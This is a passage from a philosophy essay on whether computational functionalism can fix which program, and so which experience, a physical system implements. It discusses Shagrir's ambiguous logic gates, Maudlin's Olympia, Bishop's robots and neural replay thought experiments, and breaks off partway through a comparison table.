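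Another serious objection, which Brown makes in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, is that the automata are not a computational model in the usual sense, because they don't clearly represent algorithms and can perform any computation in a single step. For example, their rules could multiply two 100-digit numbers in one transition. A Turing machine has to break the multiplication into small steps, and those steps are what we normally call the method of calculation.

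This matters because functionalists usually think that how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs affects its mental states. Chalmers could restrict the theory to automata in which each component depends on only a few neighbours, but he would need to explain why experience depends on that restriction. His requirement of separate regions raises a similar problem. A computer with virtual memory can store a value in different places depending on where there is free space. Chalmers suggests that a looser condition might cover such cases, but if he drops the requirement altogether, his theory again counts the false implementations as genuine.

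Brown's objection suggests that causal structure rules out the rock as a computer, and that we could know whether someone shares a brain's causal structure without learning much about which algorithm is running.

### Mechanisms and information

Gualtiero Piccinini offers a different way to exclude the rock. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to compute, as a heart's function is to pump blood. The rock doesn't compute because it has no such function. But Searle would ask where the function comes from. A laptop plausibly gets its function from the people who make and use it, and a brain might get its function from evolution. If so, two physically identical objects with different histories could differ in whether they compute, and a functionalist would have to say that one might be in pain while the other was not.

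Piccinini's more recent work with Neal Anderson adds a test based on information. *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* explains that a system's physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states they map onto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock that warms up in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock appears to flip its output at every step. Someone who knows only that the current state is 0 can infer that the next will be 1. But someone who knows the temperature can also tell whether this is the first 0 or the second. The mapping fails because the physical states carry more information about the computation than the computational states do.

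Putnam's mapping fails for the same reason, since you can tell from s3, but not from A, that the machine is in its third minute. So a rock that passes Chalmers's test for simple automata can still fail this one. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains how the 2024 book ranks such descriptions. A *weak* description assigns physical states to computational states and gets the transitions right. A *robust* description also passes the information test, and a *strong* one also requires that an agent could use the system to compute. The book classes a construction inspired by Chalmers's as only weak. Searle's users enter the ranking only at the strong level, so a system can implement a computation robustly whether or not anyone could use it.

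Chalmers accepts that a rock implements a few trivial automata. Anderson and Piccinini want to rule out even the claim that every physical system performs at least one computation. If their test succeeds, the mechanistic account may be less necessary. Miłkowski favours including mechanisms in an account of computation, but he writes in *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out* that Anderson and Piccinini's book has tempered his optimism about this. Kersten wonders whether the mechanistic account is now obsolete, although Anderson and Piccinini regard it as compatible with their own.

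Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, doubts that we need any such test. The same pile is fifty-two cards or one deck, and with a strange enough concept we could probably count it as any number of things. This doesn't make counting trivial, because each number is the answer to a different question. Likewise, even if every computational description were true of a wall, scientists could have good reasons for choosing one. *Computation in Context* (2024) separates two steps in the argument for triviality. The first goes from loose mappings to the claim that everything computes everything, and the second goes from that claim to the conclusion that computation is trivial. Curtis-Trudel resists the second.

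Anderson and Piccinini reply that once we fix how to divide the pile, the number of parts is an objective fact about it, whereas the arbitrary labels on a wall capture nothing about its structure or dynamics. Curtis-Trudel's approach has a further drawback for a theory of experience, because a scientist can choose which question to ask about a wall, but whether the wall is in pain can't depend on her choice. If the program for pain is one of the computations the wall performs, the functionalist has to say that the wall is in pain, however uninteresting that description is to science.

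### Objective, but not unique

If computation requires separate parts that would behave correctly even in circumstances that never arise, then it is false that everything computes everything. We would also have no reason to think that any wall, rock or bag of popcorn runs the program of a brain. Some philosophers accept these conditions even though they think computation requires more. Oron Shagrir, for example, treats Chalmers's notion of implementation as necessary for physical computation, according to *The Nature of Physical Computation*, a BSPS review of his book.

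Any theory of consciousness has to specify which physical relations matter to experience, so functionalists are entitled to a strict definition, even if it may look chosen to get the answer they want. They set the conditions once, for all systems, and the physical facts then determine which systems meet them, whereas Searle's observer chooses a new mapping for each wall. The conditions may be the wrong ones for experience, but that is a different objection from the claim that anyone can read any program into anything.

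Computation is objective in this sense, as Chalmers holds. He allows that it is observer-relative only in a weak sense, because most systems fit several descriptions and an observer can choose which one to mention. Anderson and Piccinini also defend the objectivity of computation while denying that physical systems have unique computational descriptions. On both accounts, which computations a system performs does not depend on the observer, so the premise about computation is false as McLean states it.

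This doesn't establish functionalism. Anderson and Piccinini think that consciousness probably involves physical qualities as well as computation. Kersten thinks they dismiss illusionism too quickly. It also doesn't refute McLean's argument, which needs only a weaker premise than the one about walls and rocks: that some system meets the strict conditions for two computations that go with different experiences. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement different complex automata at once. Chalmers expects that if both automata were each sufficient for a mind, a single piece of matter would have two minds.

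## One device, two logic functions: the ambiguity that strict conditions leave

A logic gate is a circuit that combines digits by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high when both input voltages are high, and low otherwise. The gate is an AND gate if high voltage stands for 1, but an OR gate if high voltage stands for 0.

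| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Each reading of the gate assigns one digit to each voltage level, and the assignment stays the same on every wire and in every run. Neither reading depends on a list of what the device has already done, as Putnam's mapping for the rock did. Both also hold for combinations of inputs that never occur, so they pass the test of counterfactual behaviour.

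Arithmetic allows a similar double reading. A device that turns 2 and 3 into 5 is adding. But if each number stands for two raised to that power, then 2 and 3 stand for 4 and 8, 5 stands for 32, and the device is multiplying 4 by 8. People multiply this way with a slide rule, by adding lengths marked on a logarithmic scale.

*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2022) distinguishes two ways one system can satisfy the conditions for several computations at once. The gate and the slide rule show *interpretative indeterminacy*, in which we agree on how to sort the physical states into types but not on what the types stand for. In *functional indeterminacy*, how to sort the states is itself open.

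### A gate with three voltage ranges

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes a gate with three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (5 to 10 volts). Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and any other combination gives a middle output. To use this gate with only two digits, we have to group the middle range either with low as 0 or with high as 1.

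| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If middle is 0 | If middle is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
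| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if middle voltages count as 0, and OR if they count as 1. The first reading puts the cut-off between 0 and 1 at 5 volts and the second puts it at 2.5. Engineers choose a cut-off for ordinary gates too. Both readings cover all nine combinations of input levels and treat each wire as a separate component, so Shagrir argues that both meet Chalmers's conditions.

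A strict version of Anderson and Piccinini's information test might exclude both readings. Under the AND reading, a low output is a 0, which is compatible with three combinations of input digits. But the voltage is low only when both inputs are low, so the physical state carries more information about the computation than the digit does. Ordinary gates might also fail such a strict test, since the exact voltage of a 0 in a real circuit can also depend slightly on the inputs.

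Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns AND into OR and OR into AND, so the three-range gate might seem to offer only a change of labels. Papayannopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem with a different device, which computes two functions that are not related by such a swap. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. If middle counts as 0, the device computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If middle counts as 1, it computes OR.

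No change of labels turns XOR into OR. XOR gives 1 for two of the four combinations of input digits, and OR gives 1 for three. Relabelling the inputs only reorders the combinations, and swapping 0 and 1 in XOR's output still leaves two combinations that give 1.

### From gates to minds

Shagrir's argument is about what someone could build from many such gates, since nobody thinks that a single gate has experiences. He adds another type of gate, whose output is always in the lower of its two input ranges. This lower-range gate computes AND whether the middle range counts as 0 or as 1. A chain of four gates that alternates lower-range gates with three-range gates computes AND, AND, AND, AND with the cut-off at 5 volts, and AND, OR, AND, OR with the cut-off at 2.5 volts.

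Two gates are enough to show that these are different computations. The lower-range gate combines inputs *a* and *b*, and the three-range gate combines the result with *c*. The output is 1 for one of the eight combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* at the higher cut-off, and for five at the lower cut-off. Swapping labels could change the count from one to seven, but not to five.

Shagrir infers that a large enough network could run two programs of the same size at the same time, one sufficient for a mind and the other possibly sufficient too. He admits he has no proof of this, partly because nobody knows which programs would be sufficient. He also thinks a network could run the *same* program twice at the same time, in different states. If both inputs to a lower-range gate are 3 volts, the gate is turning two 0s into a 0 under one reading and two 1s into a 1 under the other. He suggests that a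 whole network of this kind could have two minds, one experiencing a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one, and that they need not know about each other.

The suggestion about running the same program twice doesn't work with three ranges and two cut-offs if the program needs a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the gate's input is in the middle range, it is a 0 at the higher cut-off, so the output has to be above 5 volts. But the same input is a 1 at the lower cut-off, so the output also has to be below 2.5 volts, which is impossible. A program for a mind would presumably need something like NOT, since neurons often inhibit one another.

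Four ranges would solve this problem. From lowest to highest, they could stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the first digit for one reading and the second for the other. A NOT gate would swap the lowest range with the highest and the two middle ranges with each other. Every wire would then carry two independent digits, so the network looks more like two computers sharing wires than one ambiguous computer. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter could have two minds, and his example is a powerful future computer running two AI programs at once. Two experiences in such a machine would not be mysterious, since each could belong to a different program.

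### The multiple-computations theorem

Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The physics of implementing logic*, use Shagrir's gate to illustrate what they call the multiple-computations theorem. In its modest form, the theorem is that some computing systems perform more than one computation during the same physical process. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that the theorem follows from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates the large-scale behaviour of matter to its detailed states.

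A system's *microstate* is its exact physical state. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that are alike in some respect, such as having a voltage between 2.5 and 5 volts. Microstates can be sorted into macrostates in infinitely many ways, and according to Hemmo and Shenker, the system's physics does not favour any of them. On their account, a computation consists of the way the microstate changes plus an assignment of digits to macrostates. If we keep the physical change but sort the microstates differently, we may get a different computation.

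They assume first that any assignment that gets the steps right is enough for a computation, second that even on stricter accounts some systems complex enough to compute perform more than one computation, and third that everything is fundamentally physical. The second assumption is almost the modest theorem itself, and its support comes from examples such as Shagrir's. So the appeal to statistical mechanics helps explain why such examples exist, but it doesn't show that a brain is one. Their stronger claim, that any physical system performs infinitely many computations at once, relies on the permissive account of computation that Chalmers rejects.

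Hemmo and Shenker also use the theorem against a principle in physics, with an argument much like McLean's. According to Landauer's principle, which most physicists accept, erasing a digit must dissipate some minimum amount of energy, while flipping it need not. Suppose a device turns a low voltage into a middle one, and a middle or high voltage into a low one. If middle is 1, the device flips each digit it receives. If middle is 0, its output is always 0, so it erases each digit. But the energy the device dissipates is a fact about the world, and the principle seems to imply two different minimums for it.

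They consider two kinds of solution. We might find a reason to say that only one of the computations really takes place. Or we might amend the principle so that the minimum is either the sum of the minimums for all the computations or the largest of those minimums. A functionalist can likewise look for the one computation that matters, or revise the theory so that experience depends on all of them together.

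### Where the system ends

Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that a physical system runs a particular program only relative to three choices: where the system ends, which of its parts are the inputs and outputs, and what the states of those parts mean.

The meaning assigned to a gate's states can vary, and so can the choice of inputs and outputs. Percy illustrates the second with a circuit that has two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the second is 1 when both are. Someone who reads only the first output has an XOR gate, someone who reads only the second has an AND gate, and someone who reads both has a circuit for adding two one-digit binary numbers. His other example is a grandfather clock. The hour marks divide half a day into twelve equal parts, but the moments when the two hands overlap divide it into eleven.

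To show that a system's boundary is also a matter of choice, he imagines a blind user who types a maths question into a laptop. A robot reads the question from the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. For the user, the relevant program runs on the laptop and the robot together, but someone else could treat the laptop as a complete system. We can't separate the two machines just because light carries signals between them while electricity carries signals inside the laptop, since the laptop itself may use magnetism in its disk and light in its optical parts.

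Percy thinks computational theories of consciousness are attractive for three reasons. They make consciousness relevant to what a system does (causal relevance), they allow it to occur in any suitable material (substrate neutrality), and they attribute it to some things but not to nearly everything (discrimination). His trilemma is that every such theory he examines is under pressure to weaken at least one of these features.

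A theory might require a conscious system to have its own physical boundary, perhaps in the structure of its electromagnetic field. But a program can run on hardware without this boundary, so the requirement makes the theory less substrate-neutral. If a theory instead accepts every way of drawing the boundary, then a person and a river she is interacting with also form a system that contains the right program, and the theory loses discrimination. We could add a rule that only the highest-ranked of several overlapping systems is conscious. Percy objects that being the highest-ranked has no effects beyond those the system's parts already have, so consciousness would lose its causal relevance.

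He doesn't rule out computational theories, but he thinks their supporters should specify the program for consciousness so that others can investigate how common it is. If the program is intricate enough, we may not find it in rivers or sand. He even suggests that it might be reasonable to keep a computational theory that implies many more minds than we expected.

The problem of the river differs from the problem of the gates because the system contains the same person running the same program whether or not we include the river. Where we draw the boundary affects how many subjects we count, but not whether the person is in pain. Biological theories face a similar difficulty over whether a brain with one neuron fewer is another conscious system. A functionalist can say that the larger system *contains* a conscious subject without being one, as a house contains a kitchen without being one.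 Percy replies that functionalists would then have to explain why some additions to a conscious system leave it conscious and others don't. This is a reasonable demand, but it is separate from McLean's claim that the choice of a reading changes which experience occurs.

Percy is also slightly too generous to functionalists when he discusses meaning. He says that arbitrary meanings are no problem for theories based on causal structure, and he counts Shagrir's gate as an example of arbitrary meaning. But in the chain of gates, the choice of cut-off changes the rules that connect the digits as well as what the digits refer to. Defenders of these theories therefore have to explain why one cut-off should matter more to experience than another.

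### What the readings have in common

The functionalist's strongest reply is that experience goes with the physical organisation that all the acceptable readings share. A new reading would then change our description of a system but not its experience. Chalmers's paper *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* supports the general idea, holding that mentality depends on a system's pattern of causal organisation, so any two systems with the same pattern are alike mentally.

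This reply works well for the gate with only high and low voltages. Its output is high when both inputs are high, whichever digit high voltage represents. If we swapped 0 and 1 throughout a brain made of such gates, its states would keep the relations to one another that Putnam's machine table describes, so the swap would matter no more than shifting the labels on the wooden wheel.

The three-range gate is a harder case. Its readings share a table that uses low, middle and high. We can derive both two-digit tables from this one, but we can't recover it from either of them. The functionalist can say that the three-range table is the one that matters to experience. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst similarly propose, for computation in general, that a system's computational identity lies in its most basic structure.

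The functionalist then has to give up part of the original theory. Suppose a network of ordinary two-level gates runs a program that the theory says is sufficient for seeing red. We replace the gates with three-range ones that run the same program at the higher cut-off. If the program is sufficient, the new network must see red too, whatever it computes at the lower cut-off. To deny this, the functionalist has to say that the program was never sufficient by itself, and that the network also had to lack any finer organisation that affected what it did.

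The search for more basic structure also has no clear stopping point. If small differences within the middle range affected later voltages, a table with thirty ranges would describe the network better than a table with three. If the ranges kept being divided in this way, the "organisation" would eventually include all of the physical detail, and no silicon copy could share it with a brain.

A natural rule is to group two states together only if the difference between them has no further effects. This gives a clear answer for an idealised three-range gate, in which any two middle inputs have exactly the same effect but a low input and a middle one do not. The rule would be much harder to apply to a brain, where the size of a nerve impulse may not matter much but its exact timing can, as can the concentrations of many chemicals.

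The rule would also exclude ordinary software. When a program stores the number 7, it usually runs the same way whichever part of memory holds the number, but the hardware has to send different signals to reach different parts. If experience required a description that included every such difference, simulating a brain in software might not reproduce its experience, even if every simulated neuron behaved correctly. Some functionalists might accept this, but many find functionalism attractive partly because it allows minds in software.

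A functionalist who rejects the rule is left with Chalmers's view that each computation sufficient for an experience produces one. The network then has both experiences whichever program we describe, so the choice of a reading still doesn't change any facts. To get a contradiction, McLean would again need the premise that one physical process produces at most one experience.

In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), Shagrir objects that this option creates many problems about knowledge, undermines the assumption that the mental depends on the physical, and casts doubt on whether computational sufficiency can ground a science of the mind. His other paper explains that the extra minds would be deluded and would have no effects of their own. The worry about knowledge seems the most pressing. If one network runs two minds and only one of them matches what its body sees and says, the other might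 have exactly the thoughts that you are having now. This gives us a reason to hope that there are few such networks, but it doesn't prove that there can't be any.

### Picking one computation

Many philosophers of computation think that something outside the physical process can determine which computation a system performs. They mostly want to explain what cognitive scientists do when they say that a part of the brain computes something. A computational theory of experience needs more, because whatever determines the computation would also have to determine whether someone is in pain.

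*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2024) develops the proposal that the relevant computation is the one that contributes to the system's biological function. If natural selection favoured a circuit because it detected when two signals were *both* present, we have a reason to say that the circuit computes AND. This doesn't require an observer, so a functionalist about experience can use it. But if functions come from evolutionary history, two physically identical brains could differ in whether they are in pain, a result that also threatened Piccinini's account. Theories that base function on what a part *now* contributes to survival avoid this result, but they have to explain why a contribution to survival should affect what an experience is like.

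Shagrir prefers to appeal to content. In his view, the three-range gate implements both AND and OR but typically computes only one of them, and what its states represent determines which. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, he adds that this depends on the specific things the states represent, not only on numbers or truth values. A functionalist can take this approach only if the content doesn't come from someone else's interpretation, since that person's experience would need explaining in turn. Percy makes this objection, though he allows that dependence on an observer can work in accounts of biological function, such as Bongard and Levin's. The content could instead come from causal connections with the world, as when a state represents red because red things usually cause it. But then a person's experience would depend partly on what is outside her head, and two brains in exactly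 the same state could have different experiences.

The immediate environment can also favour one reading. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses Shagrir's example of a system that moves an arm if it receives a signal from either or both of two sensors. Suppose the three-range gate is in the middle of such a system, and the sensors give only low or high voltages. If the arm's motor starts at 2.5 volts, one active sensor moves the arm, so the gate works as an OR gate. If the motor needs 5 volts, both sensors have to be active, so the gate works as an AND gate. Anyone could check which motor the arm has, so the reading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

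But if experience depended on the motor in this way, we could change what a network experienced by replacing the motor, without changing anything inside the network. Dreams are a difficulty for this view, since people have vivid experiences while their muscles hardly respond to the brain. A functionalist could refer to the motor that the network *would* normally drive, but then present experience would depend on a connection that may be broken at the time.

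Hemmo and Shenker object that the environment can't determine which computation a system performs, because the environment has many properties of its own and interacts with the system in several ways at once. For example, two motors with different cut-offs could be connected to the same gate. If we appeal to a wider environment to choose between the motors, the same question arises about that environment. We could stop this regress by stipulating that only the interactions responsible for ordinary behaviour matter, but they argue, following Putnam, that this turns functionalism into behaviourism.

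The charge of behaviourism seems too strong. It relies on Putnam's claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs also has the right internal computation, which isn't true if computation requires separate parts that affect one another in the right way. A functionalist can use behaviour to choose between AND and OR without saying that behaviour is all that matters. The example of the two motors is more convincing. Something similar could happen in a brain if two groups of neurons responded to the same signal at different thresholds. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf suggest that a single neuronal structure may perform several cognitive functions, each with its own computation. If so, insisting on only one would be a mistake. Both computations could contribute to a single person's experience, as those for colour and shape presumably do.

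Other philosophers leave the choice to scientists. On pragmatic accounts, the relevant computation depends on what a scientist is trying to explain. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, compare the problem to choosing between scientific theories that fit the same evidence, and look to the methods scientists already use to confirm theories. These methods may well show that AND explains an animal's behaviour better than OR. But the OR reading is still true of the circuit, and if running that program is sufficient for a pain, the pain occurs even if another program explains the behaviour better.

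Hemmo and Shenker propose that experience determines which computation the brain performs. They hold that each type of mental state is identical to a certain physical property of the brain, and that this property makes one way of sorting the brain's states special. It may be convenient to describe the resulting process as a computation, but by their own account the description is no longer significant, because the physical property, not the program, makes the state an experience. Their solution also rules out having the same kind of experience in a different physical state, so a functionalist can't accept it without giving up functionalism.

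## Two robots with the same history: whether unused parts of a program can matter to experience

Putnam's rock does not run a program, because it would not have behaved correctly if things had gone differently. Functionalists need some condition of this kind. But if a person's experience consists in running a program, the condition has the odd consequence that what she feels now depends partly on what she would have done in situations that never arise. For example, whether she has a headache might depend on how she would have reacted to a fire that never broke out.

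McLean finds this hard to accept and explains why with a story about two robots. Alice-bot and Bob-bot live in identical rooms where identical events happen, so they always receive the same inputs. Alice-bot runs a program, *p*. Someone works out in advance which lines of *p* Alice-bot will never use, deletes them from a copy of the program, and loads the shorter copy into Bob-bot. The robots then carry out exactly the same operations. Suppose that *p* is sufficient for experience and that the shorter program is not, because it lacks the unused branches. Then Alice-bot is conscious and Bob-bot is not, and the only difference between them is some code in Alice-bot's memory that never runs.

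It matters which part of the program we delete. Suppose *p* includes the instruction "if the light is red, say 'red'; if it is green, say 'green'", and the light is always red. If we delete only the part about green, Bob-bot still checks the light before it says "red". If we also delete the check, Bob-bot says "red" whatever the color of the light. McLean's story must be about the first kind of deletion, because checking the light is one of the operations both robots carry out.

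### Deleting one branch at a time

Bishop had already used a similar pair of robots against Chalmers. R1 runs a program with whatever organisation Chalmers considers sufficient for experience. R2 gets the same sequence of computational states from a rock or some other open system, by Putnam's mapping. Both robots face a red square and keep reporting that it is red. Bishop then deletes the unused branches of R1's program one at a time until R1 has become a copy of R2.

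If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must fade or vanish somewhere in this series. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking some states that neither would have entered. Bishop thinks such states can't affect what a robot sees, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. In that case a rock can have it too, and functionalism implies that far too many things have experience.

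Bishop adapted this from Chalmers's own argument about replacing neurons with chips. Chalmers objected that the two series are not alike, because R1 is sensitive to its input while R2 merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answered with an example about R1's frame store, the device that holds the current camera image. If a fault makes the frame store hold a red square permanently, R1 will report red whatever is in front of the camera. But its program hasn't changed, and it reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same.

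This seems right, and people who dream are similarly cut off from their surroundings. But the fault leaves R1's program intact. If someone put a green square into the frame store, R1 would report green, whereas R2 would not respond to any such change. Bishop's example therefore shows that experience can survive without sensitivity to the outside world, but not that it can survive when the program loses the branches it would use for other inputs.

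His series also has a gap at the end. After we delete every unused branch, we still have a computer, in which the contents of some parts affect the contents of others. A rock with Putnam's labels has nothing like this. So someone could accept that unused branches never matter and still deny that the rock sees red.

*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a reply to Bishop, sets out his argument as a dilemma. Stated in terms of the rock and the robots, it is this:

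- If a system can run a program without being disposed to behave correctly in other circumstances, then Putnam's mapping is good enough, and a rock runs the program for every experience.
- If a system can't run a program without such dispositions, then two systems can go through exactly the same activity and have different experiences, because they would have behaved differently in circumstances that never arose.

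According to the reply, Bishop thinks that accepting the second option means giving up physicalism, because the two systems would differ only in counterfactual respects, which are not physical. But Alice-bot and Bob-bot do differ physically, because the extra code in Alice-bot's memory consists of charges in real circuits. McLean's materialism allows these charges to matter, since they are physical too. The second option conflicts with the stronger claim that only physical *activity* matters.

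### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, defends that stronger claim and uses it against functionalism. He argues that these three principles can't all be true:

1. **Sufficiency.** For any conscious state, there is a program such that any machine that runs it on the right input is in that state while it does so.
2. **Necessity.** A system can be conscious only if it is performing a non-trivial computation.
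3. **Dependence on activity.** If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity during some period, they have the same experiences during it, if they have any.

Maudlin thinks a computational theory of consciousness needs both sufficiency and necessity. He supports the third principle by pointing out that experiences happen at fairly precise times. If Sam has a toothache at 12:05, it is natural to think that the toothache depends on what is happening in Sam's brain at 12:05. So we can't create or destroy an experience by placing an inert object near a system if the object never interacts with the system.

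To show the conflict, Maudlin looks for the laziest machine that could be conscious. He builds it out of plumbing, but he doesn't rely on the thought that plumbing is the wrong kind of stuff. He admits that he can't understand how pulses of water could give rise to a toothache, but he finds it just as hard to understand how impulses in neurons do. He constructs the machine as follows:

1. Start with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the program for a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, and each trough stores one binary digit by being full or empty.
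2. Rearrange the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during the toothache. If Klara returns to a trough, put a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same contents.
3. Build an arm that travels along the row once, from left to right. A hose on the arm and rods on the drain plugs make it fill or empty exactly the troughs that Klara would have filled or emptied.
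4. Place a copy of Klara at each trough, frozen by a block of wood between its gears in the state that Klara would have reached at that point. Run a chain from each block to a float in the trough. If the water level ever differs from the level in Klara's original run, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and the arm stops.

The arm by itself isn't running the program, because it does the same thing whatever the troughs contain. With the frozen copies of Klara attached, the device, which Maudlin calls Olympia, responds correctly to every arrangement of full and empty troughs. When Olympia runs on the toothache input, no float moves, the chains hang slack, and the copies stay still.

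Maudlin then imagines hanging a thin strip of metal between the gears of each copy. The strips touch nothing, but if a float ever pulled out a wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal.

| Device | What moves during the toothache run | Would it respond correctly to other inputs? | Is there a toothache, if the program is what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | the arm and the water | no | no |
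| Olympia | the arm and the water | yes | yes |
| Olympia with metal strips | the arm and the water | no | no |

By the third principle, all three devices have the same experience or none of them has any. Maudlin concludes that experience can't depend on which program a system is running. He adds a version in which the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. From then on, according to the functionalist, Olympia no longer has toothaches, even though nothing that happens during a run has changed.

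A functionalist might say that the activity isn't the same in the three cases, because they differ in what would have happened under other conditions. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table on which a ball released in a certain way always takes the same path. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, it still takes that path for the same reasons, even though a ball released differently might now go somewhere else.

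He also applies the argument to brains. Suppose a future scanner records every neuron, and two recordings of one woman's brain match perfectly. Between the recordings, she lost a synapse that played no part in the recorded activity. A researcher would surely infer that she had the same experience both times, but the functionalist has to allow that she may have been unconscious the second time.

The evidence for the third principle is weaker than Maudlin suggests. He points out that we can produce pains and visual experiences by stimulating particular areas of the brain, but this is done in living brains with most of their connections in place. Nobody has compared two brains with exactly the same activity but different unused connections. Still, it is hard to believe that losing one idle synapse could make someone unconscious. A functionalist who thinks dispositions matter should probably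 say that losing a few of them makes little or no difference to experience.

### Playing a brain's activity back to it

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) discusses a similar problem with neurons instead of plumbing. A woman sees a green light and presses a button while a machine records every impulse in every neuron of her brain. Later, without the light, the machine forces each neuron to repeat its recorded voltages and overrides every other influence on it. Her neurons fire exactly as before, and her finger presses the button. The question is whether she sees green this time.

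If we say that she does, Gidon and colleagues ask us to imagine blocking all the synapses in her brain. This doesn't change the firing, since the machine already controls it. Surgeons then remove her visual cortex, and the machine continues to drive it outside her head. They could go on cutting until her neurons lay scattered. If the firing is enough for experience, the scattered neurons would still experience green.

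A functionalist like Chalmers can say that the experience stops as soon as the replay begins, because the neurons no longer affect one another's firing. Maudlin says something similar about the Arnold Zuboff story on which this one is based, where he holds that the brain no longer runs its program once we cut the connections between neurons. Gidon and colleagues point out that this would make whole-brain replay a perfect anaesthetic. An animal could show every sign of agony during an experiment and feel nothing, but if the functionalist is wrong, the experiment would torture it.

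In a later paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?*, the same researchers (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describe a replay that leaves the neurons' effects on one another intact. They simulate a network of five neurons with two inputs. Green light turns on both inputs and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one input, and only one neuron fires. The researchers record the response to green, then attach a simulated voltage clamp to each neuron. The clamp compares the neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only if the two differ.

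When Gidon and colleagues show the network a red light, the clamps supply the missing current and all five neurons fire as if the light were green. When they show it a green light, the clamps inject no current, and the neurons drive one another as they would without the clamps. But the clamps would still prevent any other response, so by the strict condition the network no longer performs the original computation. If five neurons are too few to be conscious, Gidon and colleagues invite readers to imagine a larger network that is.

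They compare the clamps to a device in a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones has decided to commit an immoral act, and someone secretly puts a device in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. Jones goes ahead on his own, so the device does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise. If so, responsibility depends on how the act actually came about, and the same might be true of experience.

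### Replies to Maudlin

Barnes argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that Olympia doesn't run the program, because in a real computation the input is an active cause of what the machine does. Klara checks whether a trough is full, and the result helps determine what Klara does next. Olympia's arm, by contrast, empties the trough because somebody fixed a rod there before the run. If Barnes is right, Olympia doesn't show that the three principles conflict.

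The water in Olympia's troughs isn't completely idle, however, because it keeps the frozen copy of Klara from starting. As the arm passes a full trough, it briefly unlatches the float, and the water holds the float up. Barnes could say that preventing an interruption is different from producing the next step. This distinction is plausible for Olympia but would be harder to apply to a brain, where a neuron may fire partly because another stayed silent.

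Klein denies that running a program on one input requires machinery for every possible input. On his account, whether a system is computing depends on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the computation, so a system can run a program on some inputs but not others. By this standard, Bob-bot runs *p* on the inputs it actually receives, just as Alice-bot does.

Klein's *Olympia and Other O-Machines* accepts that Olympia computes, but holds that it is a different kind of computer from Klara. Turing described O-machines, which can get some of their results from an "oracle" instead of working them out. Klein argues that a machine that merely reproduces a series of changes fixed in advance belongs with these, even if it would have acted like an ordinary Turing machine on other inputs. Olympia therefore poses no problem for a theory that ties experience to the organisation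 of an ordinary Turing machine.

Chalmers's theory conflicts with the third principle, because the causal organisation he appeals to in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* includes how the parts *would* have affected one another. He supports the theory mainly by arguing that a person would stay conscious if chips gradually replaced her neurons.

Maudlin thinks that functionalists who reject the third principle can't rely on arguments like this. They ask how it could matter to experience whether neurons or silicon carry the signals, but they must also say that a strip of metal that touches nothing can matter. Another problem, which McLean takes from Schwitzgebel in *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, is that anyone who doubts that a silicon brain is conscious has no reason to trust what a half-silicon person says about her experience.

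These replies suggest a requirement between the two options in Bishop's dilemma. We could require that the parts of a system affect one another during the actual run as the program describes, whatever they would have done on other inputs.

| System | Goes through the right states | Its parts actually affect one another in the right way | Would respond correctly to other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
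| Putnam's rock | yes, under his mapping | no | no |
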